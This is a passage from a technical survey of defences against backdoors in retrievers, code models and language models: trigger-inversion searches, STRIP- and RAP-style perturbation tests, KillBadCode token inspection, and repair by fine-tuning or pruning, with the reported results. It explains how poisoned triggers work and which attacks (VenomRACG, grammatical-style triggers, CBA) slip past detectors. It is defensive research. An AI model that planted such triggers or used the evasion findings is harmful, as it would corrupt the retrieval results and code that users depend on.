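AMDET thus missed about one in five backdoored SigLIP models. With CLIP, false alarms are a bigger concern. If the clean models were divided evenly among the tests, AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean CLIP models. Precision still looks high because half of the tested models had backdoors. If only 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had backdoors, AMDET would catch about nine of them and raise around 130 false alarms.

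When Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the term for the comparison with the anchor, recall fell from 97% to 0. A likely reason is that the search then settled on natural features, which the check on small changes rejected.

### Trigger inversion in a retriever

Xu, Hua and Xiao also use a trusted model in their version for retrievers. They put a soft prefix, a single adjustable vector u, before each question. Let D be the distance that the prefix moves the question's embedding, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings with and without it. The search looks for the u that maximises the average of

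D(suspect retriever) − 0.5 · D(clean reference)

with a small penalty that keeps the length of u close to that of a typical token vector. The idea is to find something that strongly affects the suspect retriever but has little effect on the reference. Three invented candidates show what the formula rewards:

| Candidate | Movement in suspect | Movement in reference | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
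| Ordinary word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Vector that disrupts any model | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The trigger scores much higher than the ordinary word. But the formula subtracts only half of the reference model's movement, so a vector that disrupts both models badly enough could score even higher.

The search runs for 120 steps on 128 questions. The detector then scores each of the other 872 questions by the highest cosine similarity between u and the input vector of any token in the question. If u is close to the vector for "author", questions containing that word will score highest. The hidden labels and the 200 repetitions are the same as for clustering and the spectral score.

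Xu and colleagues report results under the names "Neural Cleanse" and "PICCOLO", but both entries use the same implementation, with the same objective and the same scoring. They are separate sets of runs. Neither replicates the original method, since there is no search for each class and no verdict on the model as a whole. These are the separations on the MuSiQue questions, 3% of which contain the trigger:

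| Entry | Δ, untargeted backdoor | Δ, targeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| "Neural Cleanse" | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| "PICCOLO" | 39.99 | 26.72 |

The "PICCOLO" entry is slightly ahead in both columns, but a gap of less than two points could easily be due to chance, so the figures are not enough to tell which of the two original methods would work better on a retriever. Both entries did worse than clustering and the spectral score on each backdoor. The targeted backdoor was especially hard to detect, with mean AUROCs of only 64.29 and 67.74.

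Trigger inversion has an advantage when triggers are rare. The search generates its own candidate trigger, so the real one doesn't have to appear in any of the 128 questions. On the TriviaQA questions, only eight of which contained "author", the "Neural Cleanse" entry had a mean AUROC of 90.15 for the untargeted backdoor.

The runs behind that mean varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.58. Because AUROC cannot exceed 100, some runs must have fallen far below the average. The mean and standard deviation would fit a search that separated the questions perfectly in about 80% of runs and did no better than chance in the other 20%. The real distribution may be less tidy, but a defender who runs the search once cannot tell whether that run succeeded. Repeating the search and checking whether it keeps finding the same word would help, though it might also repeatedly find a natural feature.

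### How often a search recovers the real trigger

An AUROC for questions doesn't directly show whether the search has reconstructed the trigger. Li, Yang and colleagues measured this in language models they had fine-tuned as classifiers, by counting how many of the trigger's tokens appeared in the reconstruction. One trigger was the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously", and the other was the single token "mb". They planted each trigger in two ways, with ten models for each combination of trigger and method, and also tested ten clean models.

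The table gives the paper's results for Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model used to sort questions into seven topics. CSO is the paper's method, and DBS and UAT are earlier search methods. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the correct target class.

| Method | Phrase tokens recovered (of 60) | Single tokens recovered (of 20) | Backdoored models detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) |
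|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO, searching real tokens | 55 | 20 | 38 | 1 |
| Same search without the CSO penalty | 13 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| UAT | 8 | 12 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PICCOLO | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DBS | 1 | 0 | 15 | 9 |

The earlier methods almost never recovered the phrase. PICCOLO detected 31 of 40 backdoored models at the higher poisoning rate, with no false alarms, when the task was classifying film reviews as positive or negative with a smaller model, Flan-T5-small. It detected only 1 of 40 on the other model and task, which fits the complaint that such detectors are sensitive to both model and task. However, Li, Yang and colleagues were comparing the earlier methods with their own, and someone else might have tuned the earlier ones better.

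The main difficulty was that ordinary words can have the same effect as a trigger. One test on a backdoored model for film reviews ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" came first and "adept" third, while "seriously", the most telling word of the real trigger, came 830th. Words of praise also push reviews towards "positive" in a clean model, so finding them is not evidence of a backdoor.

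CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalization. It adds a penalty for candidates that change a review in the same way that real praise would. For a candidate z and a target class, it minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

M is the probability of the correct class minus that of the target class, averaged over reviews with z added. A low M means that z is effective. C is the average cosine similarity between two changes inside the model, the one that z causes and the one that leads from a real example of another class to a real example of the target class. With λ = 50, the two words compare as follows:

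| Word | M | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 |

The penalty moved "seriously" from 830th place to second and "Effective" from first to 2,354th. But searching through real tokens is slow. On a smaller model with only two classes, the search took 1,400 minutes, or about 23 hours, on one high-end graphics processor. A version that searches the continuous space took 20 minutes and detected nearly as many backdoors, but it does not recover the trigger's words.

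The penalty can also cause a detector to miss a trigger made of words that naturally suggest the target class. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target was "positive", both versions missed the backdoor in all ten models. But such a backdoor is less stealthy, because other words of praise often activate it too.

### What the search needs in a retriever

A retriever has no target class from which to build the same penalty, so the version by Xu and colleagues relies on the clean reference model instead. A word such as "France" will move the embedding of almost any question, but it should do so in both models, which lowers its score in the search. Without a reference, every word that strongly changes a question's meaning would look like a possible trigger.

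Xu and colleagues used the original retriever, from which they had made the backdoored one, as their reference. A defender would rarely have such a close match. If a hospital downloads a retriever that someone has fine-tuned on medical questions, the word "discharge" may affect that retriever and the general model it came from very differently, even without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues did not run the search on a clean retriever with such specialised training, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Li, Yang and colleagues object to relying on a clean model for the same domain, since a defender who had one could use it instead of the suspect model. Their objection is weaker if the trusted model is an older or more general version and the suspect one retrieves better.

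Long triggers may be less of a problem than they seem. AMDET inserts only one vector, but its recall in CLIP stayed above 90% for triggers of up to 15 tokens, so a single vector can apparently reproduce the effect of a whole sentence. The retriever test also requires u to resemble the trigger's own tokens, because the score compares u with the tokens in each question. A search in continuous space does not guarantee this resemblance, and Xu and colleagues tried it only with the one-word trigger "author".

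A trigger that is not a fixed word or phrase is harder to reconstruct. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) write in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods look for a static pattern in the input and fail when the trigger is a quality such as the style of an image. The grammatical errors that Long and colleagues used against retrievers are similar, because a missing article and a wrong verb ending have no token in common. Even if a search found one vector with the right effect, ungrammatical questions might not score higher on it than other questions.

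## Detectors that disturb the query or inspect its words

A defender may be able to detect a triggered query without identifying the trigger. Perturbation tests make small changes to an input and check whether the model's output changes by an unusual amount. Word inspection looks for words or code tokens that seem out of place.

### STRIP and RAP in classifiers

A trigger that works on almost any input has to outweigh the rest of that input. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, trained a classifier to label any product review containing "cf" as positive. The classifier gave that label to 99.6% of texts made of random words that included "cf". Editing the rest of a triggered text therefore has little effect on the result, while editing a clean text can easily change it.

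Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, used this difference to detect triggered images. STRIP blends the incoming image with up to 100 others and runs the classifier on each blend. If someone blends a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the classifier gives different answers. But if the 8 carries a trigger for the digit 7, every blend comes out as a 7. The score is the average entropy of the classifier's output:

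H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability the classifier gives class i for blend n. A blend adds 0 to the sum if one digit has all the probability, and 1 if two digits have half each. An input with a low H is suspicious.

The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, for example so that 1% of them fall below it. At that setting, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of five tests and 1.85% of them in the fifth. Gao and colleagues warn that STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on certain classes of image.

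For text, STRIP replaces some of the words. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) reports that STRIP missed 1.1% of triggered texts on average, with a threshold that flagged 3% of clean ones. It did much worse in 15 tests by Yang and colleagues, missing between 1% and 88% of triggered texts with a threshold set to flag 1% of clean ones. They explain that the original method assumes several trigger words in each text, while they inserted only one. If STRIP replaces half of the words, it will remove a single trigger word half of the time, and the text will then look clean.

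RAP avoids this problem by adding a word and leaving the others in place. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its input vector until adding the word to clean texts lowers the model's confidence by a chosen amount, such as 0.1. An upper limit on this drop keeps the word from also overriding a trigger. Suppose the word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.75 for one review and from 0.99 to 0.98 for another. The second review is suspicious because something in it is keeping the prediction nearly unchanged.

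RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered texts in 14 of the same 15 tests, and 9.7% in the other. It needs only two predictions for each text, but the defender must choose a class to protect and have some clean examples of it.

### Measuring changes in a retriever

A retriever has no class probabilities, so Xu and colleagues measured changes in the query's embedding or in the list of returned documents. They tested three scores:

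| Score | Edit to the question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K instability | Insert a common word such as "please" or "fact" (eight versions) | Average change in the set of returned documents |
| RAP-style | The same eight insertions | Average distance that the embedding moves |
| STRIP-style | Join the first half of the question to the second half of another (eight versions) | Entropy of the returned documents' identities |

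Top-K instability uses the Jaccard distance between two sets of retrieved documents, which is 1 minus the number of shared documents divided by the number of distinct documents across both sets. If the original question returns documents {1, 2, 3} and an edited version returns {1, 2, 4}, the sets share two of four distinct documents, so the distance is 0.5. Replacing two of the three documents gives a distance of 0.8, and replacing all three gives 1.

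If five of the eight insertions change nothing, two replace one document and one replaces two, the score is

(5 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8) / 8 = 0.225

The score doesn't depend on the order of the results, so it doesn't change when a document falls from first place to third. But the defender needs only the identities of the returned documents, so the test works even on a retriever that someone else hosts. It requires eight extra searches per question.

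The STRIP-style score is the entropy, −Σ p ln p, of the 24 pooled results from the eight joined questions, three from each, where p is each document's share of the pool. The entropy is 1.10 if every question returns the same three documents and 3.18 if all 24 results are different. A targeted backdoor might put its document in every list while the other 16 results all differ, which would lower the entropy only to 2.48.

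### Results that are too stable or too unstable

Xu and colleagues ran these tests on the same 1,000 MuSiQue questions as the other detectors, 30 of which contained the trigger:

| Score | Δ, untargeted backdoor | Δ, targeted backdoor | Mean AUROC, targeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K instability | 44.63 | 33.95 | 16.05 |
| STRIP-style | 20.59 | 22.31 | 72.31 |
| RAP-style | 11.35 | 6.33 | 43.68 |

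An AUROC of 16.05, far below chance, means that the clean question's results changed more than the triggered question's in about 84% of pairs. A defender who expected triggered questions to be unstable and blocked the highest-scoring questions would block mostly clean ones. Blocking the lowest-scoring questions instead would give an AUROC of 83.95.

A targeted backdoor can easily make results too stable, because it raises the score of its chosen passage so far above the others that adding "please" to the query does not displace it. If that passage stays in both lists of three, the lists share at least one of at most five distinct documents, so the distance between them cannot exceed 0.8, a limit that does not apply to clean questions.

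An untargeted backdoor does not promote a particular passage. It may move the query to a region where many irrelevant passages have nearly the same score, so that one extra word can change which of them rank highest. Triggered results would then be unusually unstable. This is a plausible explanation for the high Δ of 44.63, but Xu and colleagues report only Δ for the untargeted backdoor, so it is unknown whether triggered results were more or less stable than usual.

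For the targeted backdoor, Δ equals the distance between the mean AUROC and 50, apart from rounding, so the direction was the same in every run. Unlike clustering, these three scores don't need to be fitted to a random draw of questions, so a defender who repeats the test will get the same ranking. The defender still has to know whether to look at the top or the bottom of the ranking, which may depend on the kind of backdoor.

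The RAP-style result of 6.33 for the targeted backdoor could easily be chance, which would give a Δ of about 4.

Top-K instability did much better. For the untargeted backdoor, only spectral signatures, which need access to the embeddings, had a higher Δ. But the test searched only the passages associated with the questions and the first 50,000 from the corpus, instead of all 21 million. With the full index, many more passages could reach the top three, so an extra word may change the results of clean questions more often. That could make a targeted backdoor easier to spot and an untargeted one harder. As with the other detectors, there are no scores for a clean retriever to compare with.

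### What the retrieval versions leave out

The RAP-style score lacks RAP's main component, the specially trained word. Yang and colleagues adjust that word until it disturbs clean inputs by a known amount. Words like "please" and "fact" hardly change the meaning of a question, so they may leave clean questions almost as stable as triggered ones.

The STRIP-style score discards the second half of each question, which may contain the trigger. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in STRIP for text. For example, if the trigger is "author", it is lost from "Which city was the birthplace of the author of *Dracula*?" because it is in the second half. The original STRIP method is less likely to lose the trigger because it blends two images, which keeps both at least partly visible.

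Both versions also convert their measurement into an absolute distance from the median of all questions. This helps a defender who doesn't know whether triggered questions will be too stable or too unstable, but it can hide a real difference. Suppose the embedding of every triggered question moves less than those of 75% of clean questions and more than those of the other 25%. The raw measurement would have an AUROC of 25 and a Δ of 25. If the clean values are spread evenly on both sides of the median, half of them lie further from it than the triggered ones, so the converted score would have an AUROC of 50 and a Δ of 0.

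Top-K instability skips this conversion, which may be one reason it did so much better. The original STRIP and RAP skip it too, since they flag only unusually stable inputs. The low Δ values for the RAP-style and STRIP-style scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a closer adaptation would work. One such adaptation would train a RAP word to lower the similarity between clean questions and their correct documents, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

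### Looking for tokens that do not fit

Perturbation tests run the suspect model, whereas word inspection can check the text with a separate language model. An earlier method called ONION removes each word in turn and checks whether the remaining text becomes more natural, as measured by the probability a language model gives it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ONION missed only 3% to 8% of reviews containing a rare trigger word such as "mb", but it missed over 99% when the trigger was an ordinary sentence, because no single word in the sentence stood out.

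Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found that ONION also raised too many false alarms on program code, because removing a harmless token often makes a snippet look more natural. Their method, KillBadCode, combines the evidence from all the snippets in four steps:

1. Train a 4-gram model on about 2,000 clean snippets. The model estimates the probability of each token from the three tokens before it.
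2. Delete one token at a time from every suspect snippet, and record how much more natural the snippet becomes.
3. Add up these improvements for each token over the whole collection.
4. Flag the ten tokens with the highest totals and delete every snippet that contains any of them.

Suppose removing "hex" improves a snippet by 0.5 and removing "rb" improves it by 0.2. ONION would rank "hex" as more suspicious. But if these improvements occur in 3 snippets for "hex" and 200 for "rb", the totals are 1.5 and 40, so KillBadCode ranks "rb" far higher.

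Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on training data for four tasks, including code search. For each task, they poisoned 1% of the examples in five different ways. KillBadCode found every poisoned example, but in code search it also deleted between 1% and 20% of the clean examples, 6% on average. In a training set of about 250,000 examples, that average means deleting some 15,000 clean examples to remove 2,500 poisoned ones.

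These false alarms did the developer little harm. Sun and colleagues trained a search model on the remaining data, and it performed almost as well on ordinary queries as before (80.1 compared with 80.2 on a standard measure). Snippets with the trigger fell from the top 5% of results on average to around the middle, much as they ranked in a model trained on clean data. The same false alarms would matter more in the collection a retriever searches, because users could no longer find the deleted snippets.

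KillBadCode is sensitive to how it splits code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues changed the tokenizer in one set of tests, average recall dropped from 100% to 8%. They also point out that the method cannot detect whether a model has a backdoor. Someone with a downloaded retriever and no training data can use KillBadCode only to check the collection.

### How false alarms can raise recall

Sun and colleagues also replaced the 4-gram model with CodeLlama, a large language model for code. Recall was still 100% against the attack they tested, but the detector flagged 93% of the clean snippets, up from 4%. They think the larger model can use the rest of the snippet to make its predictions, so a trigger token affects those predictions less and stands out less.

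Li and colleagues tested the standard version of KillBadCode on the same collection of Python snippets in which they had tried clustering and spectral signatures. The aim was again to find the planted snippets. Each attack targeted queries containing one of three words:

| Word in the query | DeadCode | BadCode | VenomRACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "given" | 69% | 69% | 65% |
| "file" | 100% | 100% | 70% |
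| "get" | 100% | 100% | 55% |

These figures are recall, and Li and colleagues again give no false-positive rate. From the table alone, KillBadCode seems to work perfectly against most of the older attacks and fairly well against the newer one, VenomRACG. Li and colleagues then checked which tokens it had flagged. The flagged tokens always included the older attacks' triggers for "file" and "get", but never included a VenomRACG trigger for any of the three words.

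Li and colleagues also ran KillBadCode on a clean collection. It flagged exactly the same tokens as in the collection with the planted VenomRACG snippets, so the planted snippets did not influence what it flagged. KillBadCode had deleted some of these snippets only because they also contained harmless tokens that it flagged.

As with clustering, a detector that flags enough of the collection will have high recall by chance. If the ten flagged tokens appeared in 60% of all snippets, and the planted snippets were otherwise ordinary, recall would be about 60%. The true share of deleted snippets may be higher or lower, because vulnerable code may contain the flagged tokens more or less often than other code.

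A recall between 55% and 70% is a reason for doubt, because KillBadCode deletes every snippet that contains a flagged token. Flagging a trigger that all the planted snippets share would therefore give a recall of 100%. Recall is 69% for both older attacks on the word "given", even though they use different triggers. Harmless tokens may also have contributed to those figures.

The comparison between attacks is also uneven. Li and colleagues planted more snippets for the older attacks, which made those triggers easier to flag because KillBadCode adds up evidence across the collection. When they planted only ten snippets, they found all three attacks practically undetectable.

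Researchers can easily test a detector on clean data because they have the collection from before they poisoned it. A defender could instead run the detector on a trusted collection in the same programming language and see whether it flags the same tokens. They could also read the list of ten tokens and check how much of the collection the detector flags for deletion.

Inspecting a query's words works less well when the trigger belongs in the text. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes backdoors in code models that arise from biases in the training data, without any attacker. Their triggers are ordinary names in the code, which may be hard to distinguish from legitimate features. A trigger in a question given to a retriever can also be an ordinary word, such as "author" in "Who is the author of *Dracula*?", and removing it makes the question less natural.

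## Fine-tuning and pruning on clean data

A defender can try to repair a suspect retriever without first finding the trigger. The simplest repair is clean fine-tuning, which continues the retriever's training on queries and documents that the defender trusts. Neural networks tend to lose old associations as they learn from new data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and the defender hopes the model will lose the backdoor too. Defenders often combine fine-tuning with pruning, which deletes part of the network. When Xu, Hua and Xiao tried both on a backdoored retriever, neither repaired it.

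### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Let S be the defender's trusted pairs, each consisting of a query x and its correct document d⁺, and let ℓ be the contrastive loss for one pair. Clean fine-tuning adjusts the parameters θ to lower

L_clean(θ) = average of ℓ(x, d⁺; θ) over S

Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to lower a loss that is already low in a backdoored retriever. Xu and colleagues trained their backdoors on the sum of this clean loss and a malicious one.

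The example of documents A and B from the first section shows how little there is left to correct. With a single negative, the loss pushes the scores of the right and wrong documents apart with a strength of (1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability the model gives to the right document. This push is 0.009 for the clean query and 9.6 for the triggered one, about a thousand times as strong, but clean fine-tuning uses only the first. To correct the association directly, the defender would need to lower

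L_fix(θ) = average of [ ℓ(x, d⁺; θ) + γ · ℓ(x ⊕ δ, d⁺; θ) ]

where x ⊕ δ is the query with the trigger δ added and γ is a weight. The second term pairs triggered queries with their correct documents. Someone who doesn't know δ can't calculate it.

Clean fine-tuning may still weaken a backdoor indirectly, because the same parameters process clean and triggered queries, and a large enough change made for clean queries will also affect triggered ones. But when the clean loss is low, the changes tend to be small, and nothing directs them at the backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a backdoor that makes a language model reveal its fine-tuning data. It reports that the backdoor did not weaken between one and ten epochs (passes through the data), and attributes this to the large difference between the triggered instruction and the ordinary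 ones.

One way to obtain the missing term is to reconstruct the trigger first. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) searches a text encoder for words that act as triggers, then trains the encoder on inputs containing them. The paper reports that this reduced attack success to about the level of clean models. The method depends on finding the right words, so it shares the difficulties of trigger inversion. Another way is to train on a stand-in backdoor whose trigger the defender knows.

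### What pruning assumes

Fine-pruning runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each unit is, deletes the least active units and then fine-tunes the rest. As *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues) explains, the method assumes that the units responsible for a backdoor stay inactive on clean inputs and become active on triggered ones. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 0.01 on clean questions and 3 on triggered ones. Deleting it would barely affect clean questions and might disable the backdoor. But fine-pruning would probably keep a unit that averages 0.8 on clean questions and 3 on triggered ones. This could easily happen with a trigger like "author", since a retriever also has to process that word in ordinary questions.

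Magnitude pruning zeroes the weights closest to zero, regardless of activity. Developers use it to make networks smaller, assuming that small weights contribute little. It works as a defence only if the backdoor depends on small weights more than ordinary retrieval does. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat et al., 2024) cites some evidence against this from earlier work, which found that units with large norms, meaning large weights overall, are responsible for backdoors. If so, magnitude pruning would tend to keep the weights it should remove. These findings aren't conclusive, because a unit with a large norm can also contain many small weights.

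Fine-pruning can do worse than fine-tuning alone. Karim and colleagues compared them on three datasets of images containing several objects each. The attack succeeded about 85% of the time before either defence, 62% to 70% after fine-pruning, and 17% to 19% after plain fine-tuning.

### Looking for a flatter minimum

Karim and colleagues argue that a backdoored model ends up in a sharper minimum of the loss because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data. In a sharp minimum, a small change to the parameters raises the loss a lot. For example, if the loss rises by kδ²/2 when a parameter moves by δ, a move of 0.1 adds 0.5 in a sharp minimum where k is 100, but only 0.005 in a flat one where k is 1.

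They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. In image classifiers trained with four attacks, it ended up well above that of a clean model. They also proved that poisoning raises an upper limit on the curvature, but a higher limit does not mean that the curvature is higher, so the argument rests mainly on the measurements.

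If backdoors make a minimum sharp, moving the model to a flatter one might remove them. Calculating the Hessian at every step would take too long, so Fisher-information purification replaces it with the Fisher information matrix F, which it builds from the gradients of the model's log-probabilities. The method lowers

L_clean(θ) + η_F · Tr(F) + (η_r/2) · Σᵢ F̄ᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²

Tr(F), the sum of F's diagonal entries, approximates an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue, so lowering the trace favours flat minima. The last term protects clean accuracy by penalising movement of each parameter θᵢ from its starting value θ̄ᵢ, in proportion to F̄ᵢ, the parameter's importance for clean data. If F̄ᵢ is 4 for one parameter and 0.01 for another, the penalty is 400 times as large for moving the first as for moving the second the same distance. η_F and η_r weight the two added terms.

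Unlike plain fine-tuning, the method encourages changes to parameters that matter little for clean data. It calculates both F and F̄ from clean data, so it still lacks the triggered term. The trace also shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the correct answers, so its influence may fade for the same reason the ordinary gradient does.

On CIFAR-10, Fisher-information purification lowered attack success by an average of 95.9 percentage points across 14 attacks, and clean accuracy by 2.3 points. FT-SAM, an earlier method that also looks for flat minima, lowered them by 94.3 and 4.5 points. Fisher-information purification had a modest advantage over plain fine-tuning on the three datasets of images with several objects, where it lowered attack success to between 14% and 16%, compared with 17% to 19% for fine-tuning. The models in these tests were all classifiers, and Xu, Hua and Xiao did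 not try the method on a retriever.

### The test on a retriever

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an E5 retriever containing the untargeted backdoor triggered by "author" on 27,500 clean pairs. They saved the model every 5 epochs up to 30 and re-encoded the whole document collection with each saved version. In a second series, they first set the smallest 30% of the weights in the linear layers to zero and kept them at zero during fine-tuning. They did not prune the input token embeddings.

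For each dataset they asked 1,000 questions with and without the trigger, allowing at most five rounds of search. These are the F1 scores:

| Questions and treatment | Clean F1 | Triggered F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before treatment | 53.99 | 25.62 | 28.37 |
| HotpotQA, fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 30.05 |
| HotpotQA, pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 28.64 |
| TriviaQA, fine-tuning | 70.62 | 47.50 | 23.12 |
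| TriviaQA, pruning and fine-tuning | 71.74 | 47.64 | 24.10 |

On HotpotQA, neither treatment raised triggered F1. The comparison for TriviaQA has no score from before treatment, but in the main attack experiment the backdoored E5 had a triggered F1 of 46.71 on that dataset. If the two tests are comparable, the treatments recovered less than one of the roughly 25 points lost.

For each method and dataset in the table, Xu and colleagues picked the saved version with the highest triggered F1, which a defender who didn't know the trigger could not do. The best result for fine-tuning on HotpotQA was 25.46, so none of the six versions did better than the untreated model. Longer training did not steadily improve the results either.

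The repair probably did not fail for lack of training. The attack trained the model for two epochs on 27,500 clean and 2,752 poisoned examples, or about 60,000 examples counting repeats, while the repair used between 137,500 and 825,000. But the repair may have taught the model little that was new. The attack and the repair used the same number of clean pairs, and if they were the same pairs, the backdoored model had already learned them. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) reports that purifying a model with clean data filtered from its original training set preserves the model's usefulness well but may not remove the backdoor.

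The clean pairs may have contained some triggered queries by accident. If "author" is as common in them as in TriviaQA, it would occur in about 220 of the 27,500. Fine-tuning would then have included a small amount of the missing term and still failed. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they removed such questions.

Pruning seems to have affected neither ordinary retrieval nor the backdoor, which suggests that both depended mostly on the remaining 70% of the weights, or that fine-tuning compensated for the removed weights. This result is little evidence about fine-pruning, which would have deleted different parts of the network. The test also covers only one encoder, one trigger, one kind of backdoor and one learning rate. A higher learning rate, which makes each parameter update larger, or different data might work better.

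### Where fine-tuning works better

Fine-tuning removes some backdoors almost completely. Chen, Sun and colleagues compared defences on language models, including a Llama-2 model trained to recognise the emotion in a message. In one of the attacks, CBA, the attacker poisons the training data so that the backdoor activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt. In another, BadEdit, the attacker uses about 15 examples to edit a small part of the network directly, linking a rare token to the wrong answer.

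| Attack and treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CBA, before treatment | 100% | 91.3% |
| CBA, fine-tuning | 100% | 93.1% |
| CBA, fine-pruning | 14.0% | 78.9% |
| BadEdit, before treatment | 100% | 73.5% |
| BadEdit, fine-tuning | 8.7% | 94.4% |
| BadEdit, fine-pruning | 38.1% | 75.2% |

Fine-tuning had no effect on CBA but removed most of BadEdit, while fine-pruning worked better against CBA. The two methods probably also used different amounts of data. Fine-pruning used 10% of the clean samples and took 38 minutes for CBA, while fine-tuning took 227 minutes.

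The loss may help explain the difference between the attacks. BadEdit had damaged the model's ordinary performance, so fine-tuning had large errors to correct and made larger changes, whereas the CBA model already did well on clean messages. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning also cut BadEdit's success from 100% to 4.2% in the original Llama, where clean accuracy was already 91.7%. The task matters too. In the smaller GPT2-XL, fine-tuning lowered CBA's success from 74.9% to 22.6% for emotions but left it at 100% for film reviews.

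Speech models illustrate the missing term more directly. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to a particular person's voice. Fine-tuning on clean recordings from the VoxPopuli dataset left at most 2.3% attack success in the speech recogniser Whisper-medium, but lowered average attack success only from 46.5% to 32.5% in a backdoored Qwen2.5-3B model. Recordings from another dataset, VoxCeleb, worked better on the Qwen model. They removed the backdoor for one speaker whether or not they included his voice, but for another speaker they worked only when they included hers, so that the model learned the right response to the trigger itself.

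Small differences in set-up can decide whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) tested fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 image classifiers backdoored with BadNets, an attack that uses a fixed pattern as its trigger. They counted a backdoor as removed if the attack then succeeded at most 5% of the time. With the same settings, fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 models trained in BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks and defences, but from only one of eight models trained in their own set-up. The networks differed slightly, and the attack poisoned 10% of the data in BackdoorBench but 5% in the other set-up. Xu, Xu and Zhu did not isolate which difference mattered.

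A higher learning rate can force larger changes, but not necessarily useful ones. *When the World Lies* (2026) tested this on world models, networks that predict the results of actions so that an agent can learn to control something. The score is the agent's total reward, and the clean model in the comparison went through the same fine-tuning:

| Clean data | Learning rate | Backdoored: no trigger / trigger | Clean: no trigger / trigger |
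|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 / 17 | 957 / 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 / 65 | 863 / 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 / 670 | 156 / 121 |
| Low | 0.003 | 52 / 59 | 51 / 43 |

The backdoor survived fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. The highest rate eliminated the gap between triggered and ordinary performance, but it also ruined the clean model. With little data, the gap closed only because the agent failed with or without the trigger, which would look like a success to someone who measured only the gap. Xu, Hua and Xiao used a learning rate of 0.00002 for the retriever, but this is not directly comparable with the agent's rates because the networks are so different. A useful experiment would be to raise the learning rate on both the backdoored retriever and the original one.

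More clean data doesn't always help either. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that applying FT-SAM to the classification layer on top of an image encoder gave no satisfactory result with any amount of clean data tested. A different training signal can help more. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that trains on disturbed images, which in effect approximates the missing triggered term. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, this method reduced median attack success on one dataset to 16%, compared with 95% for the best existing defence. With only 1.25%, median attack success was still 27%.

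### Why normal clean accuracy is not evidence of removal

After fine-tuning, the backdoored retriever had a clean F1 of 55.51 on HotpotQA, the same as the original E5 without a backdoor. Its triggered F1 was still 30 points lower. In the Llama-2 comparison, clean accuracy after fine-tuning was 93.1% and attack success was 100% for one attack, compared with 94.4% and 8.7% for the other.

Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that removing a backdoor may improve clean accuracy by correcting distorted patterns inside the model. That may sometimes happen, but clean accuracy also rose in their CBA model, where fine-tuning removed none of the backdoor. The extra training itself is a simpler explanation.

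Xu, Xu and Zhu tested the effect of the extra training by applying the same defences to image classifiers without a working backdoor. They trained these models like the backdoored ones, but with at most ten poisoned images. For one attack, BackdoorBench's settings never lower the learning rate during training, which leaves the models less accurate than they could be. Three defences based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of clean models trained with these settings by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed only the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

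A fall in clean accuracy is also weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. Testing on triggered inputs is the only direct way to measure whether the malicious behaviour has stopped. Even then, a low attack success rate may not last, since *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that further training can bring a backdoor back.

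## Unlearning a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

Clean fine-tuning has no loss term that pairs triggered queries with their correct documents. Unlearning is meant to supply that term, or a substitute, by training the model on inputs that activate the backdoor. This works very well when the defender knows the trigger. Otherwise, the defender can search for a worst-case pattern, use a detector to pick out suspicious inputs, or plant a second backdoor and hope that removing it also removes the first.

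### When the defender knows the trigger

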